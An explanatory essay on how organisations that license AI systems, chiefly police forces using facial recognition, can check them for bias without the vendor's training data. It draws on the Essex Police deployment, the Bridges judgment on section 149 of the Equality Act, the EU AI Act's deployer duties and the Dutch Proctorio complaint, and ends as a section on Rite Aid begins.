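# A deployer's duty to verify procured AI without access to the vendor's training data

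## What a deployer must find out, and what the vendor keeps back

Many organisations use AI systems that someone else built, such as a police force that licenses face recognition software or an employer that subscribes to a service that ranks job applicants. The organisation that uses such a system under its own authority is the deployer, and the company that builds or supplies it is the vendor. The European Union's AI Act also uses the term "deployer" but calls the builder the "provider" (see the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

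The vendor holds the training data, the examples from which the model learned, and usually keeps it secret because it is valuable or contains personal information. The deployer decides where and on whom to use the system, and its staff act on the results. Under laws on discrimination and on AI, the deployer is expected to find out something about the system's bias and safety even without the training data.

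### A police force buys face recognition

Essex Police, which covers a county east of London, has used live facial recognition since August 2024. Cameras film people walking down a street, and software compares each face with a watchlist, a set of pictures of people the police want to find. Each comparison produces a score, and the system raises an alert when the score is above a threshold, which the force sets on a scale from 1 to 100. An officer then decides whether to approach the person.

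The force has a contract with Digital Barriers, which supplies software made by another company, Corsight. Police forces mainly use software from private companies such as NEC, Cognitec and Idemia, according to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office.

British public bodies often write an equality impact assessment to record how they considered a policy's effects on protected groups. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), written for this purchase by the officer who authorises the deployments, lists nine pieces of evidence. The supplier provided two of them during procurement, the results of 2022 tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the US Department of Homeland Security. Most of the others are studies and certificates that came later. The entry that comes closest to covering the training data is an audit scheme for "algorithms, models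 and datasets", and one of the standards in that entry concerns medical images for 3D printing. In October 2023 an advisory group asked the force where the software's data came from. The recorded response is "Feedback considered and actioned during pilot".

The force also ran its own checks. A contractor carried out a security check, and over two days in July 2024 the force tested the system on police officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities. The test produced no false alerts at a threshold of 45, and the force chose the more cautious 55 for street use.

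### How a gap in the training data becomes an error

The AI Act defines training data as the data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", the numbers inside a model that nobody sets by hand. For face recognition, the data are photographs, typically several of each person. The training program takes pairs of photographs and adjusts the parameters until two photographs of the same person get a high score and photographs of two different people get a low one.

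If few of the training photographs show Black women, a face recognition model gets little training in telling one Black woman from another. It will then tend to give two strangers from that group a higher similarity score than two strangers from a group with plenty of photographs. Because the same threshold applies to everyone, the model wrongly matches more strangers from the underrepresented group. Bias can also come from the decisions recorded in the data. If a firm's managers rarely hired women, a model trained on their past choices can reproduce that preference however many women applied.

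The Essex case suggests that bias can be judged without seeing the training data. University of Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past the cameras in February 2025 and found that, at the force's threshold, the software correctly picked out Black people on the watchlist more often than white people, by about 10 in every 100. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reported a suggestion that training on Black faces might be the cause, and that a change of settings might correct it. Checking that explanation would take Corsight's data, though finding the disparity did not.

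### Counting errors

A disparity is a difference between groups of people in how often a system errs or favours them. "How often" needs a denominator, the number of people the system examined, and face recognition has two of these. A true positive is an alert for someone who is on the watchlist, and a false positive is an alert for someone who is not. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of watchlisted people passing the system whom it correctly flags. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of everyone else whom it wrongly flags. Here is an invented day at one camera:

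| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| On the watchlist and walked past | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 45 | 18 |
| TPIR | 90% | 90% |
| Not on the watchlist and walked past | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 8 | 6 |
| FPIR | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Group A has more false alerts than group B, eight to six, but an innocent member of group B is three times as likely to be stopped by mistake.

The choice of denominator changes how accurate a system looks, even when results aren't broken down by group. POST reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in London in 2024–25 were true, and that the false positive rate was 0.0003%. The same ten false alerts amount to about one in 200 alerts, which matters to an officer looking at an alert, and about three per million faces scanned, which matters to a passer-by.

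Ordinary use supplies only some of the figures in such a table. When the system misses a wanted person, the miss is not recorded, so nobody can calculate the TPIR from live records. A force that counts faces without knowing whose they are also doesn't know how many people from each group it scanned, which it needs to calculate error rates by group. Essex Police explains in *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) that, outside occasional deep-dive analyses, it collects no demographic data on its watchlists because it fills them from crime data and intelligence alone. That is a reason to think the lists are not drawn up by race, but it has no bearing on whether the software makes more errors for some of the people on them. Testers avoid these problems by planting people whose identity and ethnicity they know.

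### What the deployer itself controls

Training data are one of several sources of disparity. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, wants police forces to test routinely for bias from "technology design, training data, or watchlist composition", as quoted in Sky News' *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* (2026). The deployer draws up the watchlist and makes other choices that matter as much.

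The threshold is the clearest example of what a deployer must find out. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, reports tests of Corsight's software on street footage of 401 recruited people walking past police cameras. With a very large watchlist of 180,000 pictures and a threshold of 40, the software wrongly flagged Black participants on 6.98% of their walks and white participants on 0.30%. At 55 the rates were 0.54% and zero, but there were only seven false alerts, too few for the difference to be statistically significant. At 63 there were no false alerts, but the true positive identification rate (TPIR) had dropped from 95% to 83%. The model and its training data were the same at every threshold.

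Deployers do not always pick the fairer setting. British forces also use Cognitec's software to search a national database of custody photographs for matches to a still picture of a suspect. According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned in September 2024 that this system suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. They ordered a higher threshold for matches, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month.

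The quality of the pictures matters too. Jennings reports four false alerts in Essex, out of some 2.6 million faces. The first, in October 2024, came from a thumbnail uploaded in place of the original photograph. The force and Corsight reconfigured the software to reject such images, but in August 2025 a picture of only 1.9 kilobytes got through and caused another false alert. The third scored 55.19, just over the threshold. The fourth scored 75.46, far above the level at which the National Physical Laboratory's test produced no false alerts. Its picture was a large file, but it showed a missing child in profile, whereas the laboratory used custody-style photographs in its watchlist. A threshold that is safe for one kind of picture may therefore not be safe for another.

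Location and lighting also affect the TPIR. In the laboratory's evaluation, the TPIR at threshold 55 ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another day at Piccadilly Circus, a slightly wider spread than the one between demographic groups. The two spreads may partly reflect the same effect, since more Black participants came on the Piccadilly day.

False alerts rise roughly in proportion to the length of the watchlist, so a list ten times as long produces about ten times as many. Who the police search for also matters. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec system with searches for people who were not in the database, so that every match was wrong, and looked at who came up as the best match. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.7 (Cognitec's scale differs from Corsight's), Black women made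 up 37% of the people wrongly put forward. When the searches were reweighted to mirror actual arrests, that fell to 9%. The report concluded that the mix of people searched for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. The algorithm still has an effect, since Asian men account for about 7% of the arrests used in the reweighting but 27% of the wrong matches.

Last, staff have to act on what the system returns. Police inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a match from a still-image search is intelligence, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. A mistaken match can lead to an arrest, as Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* describes. Officers took the man, named Choudhury,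 into custody even though he offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, which happened 100 miles away. His photograph was in the system only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out.

### Levels of access

How much of this a deployer can examine depends on what the vendor opens to it. From least to most, the levels are:

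1. Documents, such as instructions for use, test reports and certificates.
2. Inputs and outputs. The deployer submits pictures or records of its own choosing and reads what comes back. Judging a system this way is output testing, or black-box testing.
3. Logs and scores. The deployer also sees the number behind each result. The National Physical Laboratory ran Corsight's software once at a lenient threshold of 35, and kept the best score for every appearance of a face, which gave it the error rates at every higher threshold. A tester who sees only alerts must start again for each setting.
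4. The model itself. With a copy, testers can run it without limit, study how it arrives at a score, and retrain it.
5. The training data.

A buyer normally gets the documents and can use the system case by case, but does not necessarily have the right to run thousands of test pictures through it. Whether the buyer also gets scores and logs depends on the product and the contract. Essex clearly had scores, since Jennings reports them to two decimal places. Vendors of commercial systems seldom hand over the model and almost never the training data, and a reseller may have neither. The main exception is open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run, though usually without the training data. Researchers disagree about how much outsiders need the deeper levels of access.

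### Enquiries, results and safety

The law can place two kinds of duty on a deployer. One is a duty to make proper enquiries, which concerns conduct: what the organisation asked, when it asked, and what it did with the answers. Britain's public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, is of this kind. In the Bridges case of 2020, the Court of Appeal faulted a police force for doing too little to check its software for bias. Jennings reads the duty as requiring "reasonable endeavours" to get independent test results from the supplier, and as continuing after purchase.

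The other is liability for a discriminatory result, which concerns what happened to people. A force that asks no questions and happens to buy a fair system has failed in its enquiries but has not discriminated against anyone. A force may still treat some group unlawfully after careful testing, and its test reports will not necessarily protect it.

Checking for bias also differs from checking for safety. A bias check compares groups, so it requires knowing who belongs to each group and having enough people in each. A safety check tests whether the system could seriously harm anyone, including through rare failures, attacks or misuse. A system that fails equally often for every group passes the bias check but may still be dangerous. In Essex, the security check and the trials under heavy load and in different weather were safety checks, while the Cambridge comparison of ethnic groups was a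 bias check. AI assistants that can send messages or change files need much more safety checking, and average error rates are less useful for it because a single bad action may cause serious harm.

A deployer therefore has to work out what it can establish from the outside, and when that is enough. Evidence that satisfies a duty to enquire may not be enough to defend a claim by someone the police wrongly stopped. In Essex, outside testing found the disparity in correct identifications but could not explain it, so the force went back to its supplier, Corsight, which changed the algorithm and reported that the disparity had shrunk. An outside tester can check that report by running the same footage through the new version.

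## The British equality duty and the Bridges judgment

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, to advance equality of opportunity, and to foster good relations between people who share a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, and people who do not. The section does not mention software or vendors. To understand how it applies to a purchased algorithm, lawyers rely mostly on the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

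### Two days in Cardiff

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who lives in Cardiff, brought his claim with the support of the human rights organisation Liberty. South Wales Police led the national trials of live facial recognition, using NeoFace Watch, software licensed from the technology company NEC. Between May 2017 and April 2019 the force used it at about 50 large public events, with watchlists of 400 to 800 people, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces.

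Bridges said the cameras had filmed him twice, on a busy shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. On the shopping street the software produced ten matches, two of them wrong, and the police made two arrests. At the exhibition it produced one match, which was correct.

Bridges applied for judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, alleging breaches of privacy, data protection and equality law. The High Court dismissed the whole claim in September 2019. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on three of its five grounds, including the equality duty. In *Burning Bridges*, the legal scholar Zalnieriute calls the case the world's first successful legal challenge to automated facial recognition.

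Bridges argued that facial recognition software can be biased, that the force had never found out whether its own software, NeoFace Watch, was biased, and that this failure alone broke the law. He did not allege that NeoFace Watch was biased, and he had no evidence that it was. The force had written an equality impact assessment in April 2017, before the trial began, under the heading "Initial Assessment". "Initial" meant that the assessment had raised no concerns worth investigating further, and the force never wrote another.

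### Why the High Court found no breach

The two High Court judges thought the complaint had "an air of unreality". They found no specific reason why the force should have suspected in April 2017 that the software worked less well for women or people from ethnic minorities. Bridges's expert witness, Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, had said that a system's accuracy could depend on its training data, and that a force that did not know what was in those data would find it difficult to confirm whether the system was biased. The judges remarked that "The opposite is, of course, also true", apparently meaning that not knowing the data is not evidence of bias or of its absence.

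The judges were also impressed that an officer looked at every match before anyone approached a member of the public, and that another officer, Dominic Edgell, had reviewed the results of past deployments and found virtually no difference by race or sex. They dismissed as "mere speculation" the argument that the force should have looked for information about unequal effects.

### What the Court of Appeal held

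The Court of Appeal said that requiring evidence of bias before investigating would "put the cart before the horse". If a public body had to investigate only once it had grounds for suspicion, a body that never looked for bias would never have to investigate. The judges said the duty is meant to ensure that a public body does not inadvertently overlook information it should take into account.

The court tied this to the duty's origin. In 1999 a public inquiry into the police handling of the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, found institutional racism. Parliament responded the next year by requiring public bodies to consider race in advance. Earlier law had mainly made people liable if they could be shown to have discriminated. Section 149 extends the duty to other characteristics.

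From earlier cases, chiefly one about disability benefits in 2013, the court drew six principles:

1. A public body must fulfil the duty before and at the time it considers a policy.
2. It must do so in substance, with rigour and an open mind, and not by "ticking boxes".
3. It cannot delegate the duty.
4. The duty carries on after the body has made its decision.
5. A body that lacks the information it needs must go and get it, which will often mean consulting the groups concerned.
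6. Once it has rigorously considered the effect on equality, the body decides for itself how much weight to give that effect.

The court also acknowledged that what the duty requires depends on the context, and that it "does not require the impossible". A public body must take reasonable steps to find out what it does not yet know about how a policy might affect people of different races and sexes.

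The third principle means that a force buying software cannot rely on a vendor's assurance in place of its own enquiries, even if the assurance is honest and correct. The fourth means that an assessment made at the time of purchase is not enough. Whatever South Wales Police could fairly have known in April 2017, by the autumn of 2018 it had an expert's warning, in Jain's witness statement, that such systems can be biased. In *Bridges v South Wales Police*, Goulding (2021), a lawyer at Liberty, took the main lesson from the fifth principle, that public authorities cannot rely on a lack of evidence to discharge the duty.

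The sixth principle is the most favourable to the police. Both sides agreed that section 149 governs process, not outcome. A force that measured a small disparity, thought seriously about it and carried on would not breach section 149 by doing so, though it could still face a discrimination claim. The court said process still matters because it tends to produce better decisions, makes public bodies accountable, and reassures people of every race and sex that someone has considered their interests.

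South Wales Police had argued that it was still reviewing each event as the trial went on, and the High Court had accepted that as the right approach. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that the duty is the same in a trial and that, if anything, it is more important to gather the information then, before the force has committed itself.

### The human check

Under the force's procedure, a match led to a stop only if at least two people, including a police officer, decided to act on it. The Court of Appeal gave three reasons why this "human failsafe" did not meet the duty. The check was immaterial in principle, because section 149 is about the enquiries a body makes. People also make mistakes, and the judges cited the warning that criminal courts give juries about how easily a witness can misidentify a stranger. Most importantly, the check did not address Bridges's complaint that the force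 had not informed itself about its software.

The officers' check also has a practical weakness, because they see only the faces that the software flags. If it flags innocent Black passers-by more often than innocent white ones, and the officers reject the same proportion of each, the disparity remains after the check. The pairs they compare are also hard to tell apart, because the software selected them for looking alike.

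### The officer's figures

Edgell reviewed deployments from mid-2017 to June 2018, which produced 82 true alerts and 208 false ones. He recorded 98% of the people in the true alerts as "white north European", and 98.5% of those in the false alerts. Because these percentages were almost identical, he concluded that he had seen no bias.

The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because it leaves out everybody who walked past without triggering an alert. Of the 208 false alerts, 98.5% is 205, which leaves three for everyone else. Whether three is a lot depends on how many such people there were, and the system had deleted their data at once to protect their privacy. Suppose, for the arithmetic, that 100,000 people who were not on the watchlist had passed the cameras:

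| Share of the crowd who were not white north European | Number of them | False alerts among them | Their false alert rate | Rate for white north Europeans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 3 | 0.30% | 0.21% |
| 1.4% | 1,442 | 3 | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 3 | 0.06% | 0.22% |

If they were 1% of the crowd, the software wrongly flagged them almost one and a half times as often as white people. If they were 5%, it wrongly flagged them about a quarter as often. The rates would be equal if they were 3/208, or about 1.4%, of the crowd. The total of 100,000 is invented, but changing it would scale all the rates equally and leave the ratios the same.

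Knowing the crowd's makeup would not have settled the matter either, because three false alerts is a small number. If this group made up 1% of the crowd, software that treated everyone alike would produce about two false alerts for it, and chance alone would raise that to three or more about a third of the time. At 5%, it would produce about ten, so three would be surprisingly few. A share of 5% or more is plausible at events in a city like Cardiff, and Edgell's figures would then seem to favour the force. But the software is most likely to confuse a passer-by with someone of the same sex and ethnicity, so a mostly white watchlist would also keep the number down. The same software could give a different result with a different list.

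The figures for men and women have the same defect. Among men, 124 of 188 alerts were false (66%), and among women, 84 of 102 (82%). An alert for a woman was more likely to be wrong, which seems inconsistent with a finding of no bias. Yet if more than about 40% of the crowd were women, the software wrongly flagged a smaller share of the women who walked past than of the men. Many of the false alerts for women also came from two people on the watchlist with "lamb" faces, the vendor's term for faces so generic that they easily match strangers. Removing those two people from the watchlist might have changed the result more than any change to the software.

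The Court of Appeal did not do this arithmetic, but it said that checking for bias would require knowing the race and sex of everyone the cameras captured, which was the missing denominator. The judges accepted that the force could not have this information, and did not suggest that it should keep more data on passers-by. But they said the software might still have a bias built into it, "which needs to be tested". They added that Edgell was not an expert on the technical side.

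### The vendor's statement

NEC's evidence came from Paul Roberts, who ran its facial recognition business in Britain. He said the exact make-up, scale and sources of the training data were commercially sensitive and NEC could not release them. But he said the data held roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide spectrum of ethnicities from different regions of the world, and that NEC had put great care, effort and money into ensuring this. He also objected that Jain had described facial recognition in general and not NeoFace Watch.

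Jain conceded in his reply that he couldn't comment on whether this particular system discriminated, since he had no access to the training data. He said that the force could not tell either, for the same reason, and that Roberts's assurances were not enough to show that the algorithm was unbiased.

The court declined to choose between the two men, because that is not its job in judicial review. Two observations were enough to decide the point. South Wales Police had obtained the statement in November 2018 to answer Bridges's claim, not to carry out its duty. The force had also never tried to satisfy itself, "either directly or by way of independent verification", that the software was free of unacceptable bias on grounds of race or sex. Commercial confidentiality might be an understandable reason for NEC to withhold its data, but it did not enable a public authority to discharge a duty it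 could not delegate.

The court found that South Wales Police had not done all it reasonably could. It declared that the force had breached section 149 before and during both deployments "and on an ongoing basis". By agreement between the parties, it made no further order. The judges said they hoped that every force using the technology in future would want to satisfy itself that it had done everything reasonable to make sure the software was not biased.

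### Whether a force must refuse a secretive vendor

Jain thought that confirming whether a system is biased requires, at a minimum, statistics on its training data, such as the numbers of men and women and of different races. The Court of Appeal neither adopted nor rejected this view. Vendors almost never hand over their training data, so a buyer needs to know whether testing the software from outside would be enough.

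The judgment gives some support to a strict reading. The court said that Jain could not comment on NeoFace Watch because the manufacturer would not release the details "so that it could be tested", and immediately added that this did not enable a public authority to discharge its duty. On its face, this means the secrecy itself prevents compliance, and a police force that cannot get the details would have to buy another system or do without. The court's remark about not requiring the impossible is a weak answer to this, because a force can always decline to buy the system.

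But the court wanted the software verified, and it did not mention the composition of the training data when it named the two ways of doing so. An outside laboratory that runs known faces through the program and counts its errors for each group is verifying the software independently, in the ordinary sense of the words. The enquiries the court described concern a policy's effect on people, which is what such a test measures. The sixth principle supports this reading. If a force may lawfully continue after it has found a disparity and weighed it properly, it would be strange if section 149 obliged it to abandon a system that had tested well, only because the force hadn't seen the training photographs.

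Training data statistics would also be less informative than Jain's evidence suggests. Even if an auditor had confirmed Roberts's claim that half the faces were female, South Wales Police would not have known how often the software wrongly flagged women on a Cardiff street with the force's threshold and watchlist. The Cambridge researchers found the Essex disparity without any of the training data.

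One good argument for the strict reading remains, which is that a test only covers the groups its organisers recruit in sufficient numbers. A trial with a few hundred volunteers may include only a handful from a small minority, and statistics on the training data could show that the software was trained on few faces from that group. This is a reason to ask for the statistics and record the vendor's answer, even when a force intends to rely on tests.

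The duty probably allows a force to buy from a vendor that keeps its training data secret, provided that someone independent can test the software thoroughly under conditions like those in which the force will use it. If the vendor also refuses to allow testing, the force has no way to satisfy itself, and *Bridges* gives it no excuse for going ahead. The tests would also need repeating, because Roberts told the court that NEC typically released a new version of its algorithm every year, with additional training, and a result for one version does not establish much about the next.

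British police forces have since had their systems independently tested, notably by the National Physical Laboratory. No court has yet ruled on whether such tests satisfy section 149.

### The Metropolitan Police case of 2026

A court could have ruled on it in April 2026. In February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned Thompson and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give his fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy on live facial recognition, represented by two of the barristers who had argued Bridges's appeal.

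In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) dismissed the claim that the policy left officers too much freedom to choose where to put the cameras. They held that its limits on purpose, place and watchlist were clear enough. They recorded that the claimants raised no issue under the equality duty. Thompson's barrister suggested that the policy might lead to more deployments in areas where ethnic minorities live, but the judges said he had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk of race discrimination. They accepted that a policy with a discriminatory effect could fail the test of legality, but found the submissions insufficient to show that this one did.

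Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, calls this a missed opportunity, given what section 149 requires. The claimants may have had a tactical reason, although the judgment does not give one. South Wales Police had no independent tests when Bridges sued. The Metropolitan Police had results from the National Physical Laboratory, and the claimants challenged neither the laboratory's method nor its conclusions under test conditions, so a claim that the force had failed to make enquiries would have been much harder to win. The case gives at most indirect support to the view that output testing is enough, because the judges did not have to consider the question.

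Edgell's method is becoming less useful as false alerts become rarer. About 72% of the South Wales alerts he reviewed were false. In London, in roughly the first eight months of 2024, 2.1% of alerts were false, and there was one false alert for every 33,435 faces. The force raised its threshold that July, from 0.6 to 0.62 and then to 0.64. There were no false alerts among the 453 alerts from 11 September to the end of the year, and 12 between January and 10 October 2025. Twelve false alerts are too few to compare one ethnic group with another, so a force has to rely more on controlled tests to find out which groups its errors affect most.

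Thompson is seeking to appeal against the decision, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*, which also disclosed that the Metropolitan Police had paid him a settlement for the stop itself.

### When the duty calls for statistics

Little case law seems to have built on the equality part of *Bridges*, though judges still find breaches of section 149, as one did against the Home Office over a woman's detention at Heathrow airport (Solicitors Journal, *Rosina Davis v SSHD*). The most useful recent decision for buyers of AI is *ACN*, in which a bisexual asylum seeker argued that section 149 required the Home Secretary to monitor statistically how the government housed LGBT+ asylum seekers. 1 Crown Office Row, the chambers of the barristers who won, describes the case in *David Manknell KC and Edward Waldegrave in successful defence of Equality Act* (2026).

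The judge rejected the argument. According to Solicitors Journal's *ACN v Secretary of State*, he reasoned that officials decided each person's accommodation individually, that nothing showed the policy was harming LGBT+ people as a group, and that statistics would inform neither the policy nor any single decision. He distinguished earlier cases about delays in housing disabled people, pregnant women and new mothers, where officials needed figures to know whether their policies were working.

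*ACN* would only weakly support a police force's argument that it needn't collect error rates by race because an officer considers each alert individually. The software applies one threshold to everybody before any officer is involved, and the Court of Appeal has held that the officer's check is no substitute for information about the software. The force also sets that threshold for everyone at once, and error rates would inform that decision. On these points facial recognition is closer to the cases about delays, in which the courts did expect statistics.

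### The regulator and the government's plans

The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, published the guidance *Artificial Intelligence: meeting the Public Sector Equality Duty* in September 2022. It also intervened in the Thompson case. Holgate and Farbey record its position that responsible use of live facial recognition can help prevent crime, but that clear rules must limit it to necessary and proportionate uses, with a higher justification for use at protests. The Commission's lawyers urged the court to treat the technology as more intrusive than the judges in *Bridges* had thought, but the court saw no reason to do so.

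The Commission's statistician supplied a total that Edgell had lacked: the police scanned 1,707,194 people across 130 London deployments between September 2024 and May 2025. With that total, one can calculate an error rate for the whole crowd, but not for any ethnic group within it.

Section 149 binds public bodies and those who carry out public functions. A shop or an employer that buys the same software is not normally subject to it. The law firm Gowling WLG made this point in *Facial recognition*, written after the judgment, but thought that courts would expect private users to satisfy themselves about bias too. Private companies are still subject to the Act's ban on discrimination.

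Legislation may eventually be more specific. On 4 November 2026 the government responded to a consultation on police use of biometrics, and the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) announced that the government intends to legislate. The law would cover the police and other public bodies, and would set specific powers and obligations for those allowed to use the technology. It would also create an independent oversight body to take over and expand the work of existing watchdogs, with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Earlier in the year, Big Brother Watch had welcomed the prospect of a law but objected to the government's concurrent plan for a fivefold increase in the technology.

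An oversight body of this kind could answer the question that *Bridges* left open by setting a standard for how much testing a force needs and which groups the test must include. It could also arrange one good trial of each product, so that forces need not each commission their own. Unless Parliament also changes section 149, however, each force would still have to consider for itself what the results mean for its own streets and watchlists, because it could not delegate the duty.

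## How other laws divide responsibility between vendor and deployer

*Bridges* binds only British public bodies. Other deployers are subject to other laws, which differ on how far a deployer may rely on the vendor's claims. The EU's AI Act requires the vendor to do most of the testing and lets the deployer work from the vendor's instructions. Under American employment law, an employer can be liable for a tool's effect on applicants, whatever the vendor promised.

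### What the AI Act requires of the vendor

The AI Act sets its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. Under Article 10, the vendor of such a system must examine its training data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take measures to correct them. The data must also be sufficiently representative for the system's purpose and the setting in which people will use it.

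Article 13 of the EU AI Act entitles the buyer to instructions for use, but not to the training data. The instructions must state the system's purpose, the accuracy the vendor measured, and the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. They must also cover performance for particular groups and relevant facts about the training data, but only "when appropriate", which leaves the vendor some room to say little about either.

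For most high-risk uses other than biometrics, the vendor assesses whether its own system complies. The regulator can demand the training data, but the deployer has no such right. A deployer that relies on the instructions therefore depends on the vendor's own account, given under threat of a fine.

### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires the deployer to use the system according to the instructions, assign trained people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. For face recognition, the input data include the watchlist pictures. If the Act applied in Essex, the 1.9-kilobyte picture that caused a false alert would be the force's responsibility, however good Corsight's training data were.

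The deployer must also monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the vendor and the regulator and stop using the system.

Article 26 does not require the deployer to test for bias. If the instructions do not mention older applicants, for example, an employer can follow them and never find out that its ranking tool works badly for that group. The duty to stop using the tool applies only once the employer has a reason for concern. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal held that public bodies cannot wait for such a reason.

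Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it will affect, what harm they might suffer, who will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. The deployer must send the results to the regulator. An ordinary company that buys a tool to rank job applicants does not have to do any of this.

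In similar cases, the deployer may reuse an earlier assessment, including the vendor's, but must update anything that has changed. A vendor can write most of the part about how the system tends to fail, but it cannot know which of a city's benefit claimants the system will score or who will handle their complaints. An assessment copied whole from the vendor would therefore lack much of what Article 27 requires.

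### Using sensitive data to look for bias

EU data protection law generally prohibits deployers from processing the sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health, that a bias test needs. The AI Act originally made an exception only for vendors of high-risk systems. Article 4a, which the EU added in July 2026, extends the exception to deployers and to vendors of other systems and models.

The conditions, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, are strict:

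- The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination.
- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The deployer must limit reuse of the data, secure them, control who has access and record why it needed them.
- No other party may receive or access the data.
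- The deployer must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

Suppose an employer asks applicants for their ethnicity and finds that its ranking tool shortlists 30% of white applicants and 18% of Black applicants. It could tell the vendor these percentages, but the fourth condition would prevent it from sharing the individual records from which the vendor might work out the cause. The condition also makes it doubtful whether an outside laboratory could do the test, unless the law treats a contractor working under the employer's instructions as part of the employer. Under the deletion rule, the employer may have to collect data again to test the next version.

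Article 4a explicitly does not require deployers to look for bias, but a deployer can no longer simply say that data protection law prevented it from checking.

A police force that doesn't know how many people of each race passed by might want software to guess the race of each passer-by. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, but it exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets and some categorising in law enforcement.

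### When the EU duties start

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Technical standards were late, and the EU postponed the duties a few days before that date through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

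According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system sold before December 2027 comes under the rules only if it is substantially modified afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified. A private employer could therefore use a tool bought in 2027 for years without any right to the Article 13 information, unless its contract provides one.

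The postponement covers only the Act's third chapter, which contains Articles 10, 13, 26 and 27. Article 4a is in the first chapter, so deployers can apparently use it now. Article 5 already applies, and it allows police to use live face recognition in public only for a few listed purposes. They need prior authorisation except in urgent cases, and they must first complete the assessment that Article 27 describes. Police forces in the EU that use live face recognition therefore have to do that assessment earlier than most other deployers. Deployers must also support the development of their staff's "AI literacy". Before the Omnibus softened this duty, they had to ensure a sufficient level of it.

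### The Dutch exam software

European equality law applies alongside the AI Act. If someone who complains of discrimination shows facts that suggest it, the organisation must prove that there was none. A deployer of bought software must then explain a system that it did not build.

Robin Pocornie, a Black student at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, sat exams at home during the pandemic. The university used Proctorio, software that monitors students through their webcams and checks that a face is visible. Pocornie said it repeatedly failed to detect her face, and that she had to shine a lamp on herself to be let in. She complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, whose rulings are not legally binding.

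In an interim ruling in December 2022, the Institute found that she had presented enough evidence to raise a presumption of indirect discrimination. She had no access to Proctorio's code or data, but she could describe what had happened to her, and research showed that face detection often works less well on darker skin. The university, not Proctorio, then had to disprove the presumption.

The university then submitted an analysis of records from its exam sessions. In October 2023 the Institute accepted that the software had not disadvantaged Pocornie because of her race. It also found that the university had discriminated by not investigating her complaint carefully enough.

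The deployer's own logs were enough to decide the question about the software without the training data. But they settled only whether Pocornie herself was worse off, and are weak evidence about whether Proctorio fails more often for dark-skinned students in general. Testing that would require comparing many students whose skin colour the tester knew. The finding on the complaint is perhaps more useful to other deployers, because an organisation that can't see inside its software will often learn of a bias from a complaint. The university handled this complaint badly, although it was the one check that took almost no effort.

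### Rite Aid

The closest US equivalent to *Bridges* concerns a private company. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, can sue over "unfair" business practices, including careless ones that cause substantial harm to consumers. In December 2023 it sued Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had bought face recognition from two vendors to spot suspected shoplifters. Progressive Grocer reports that the programme ran in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020.

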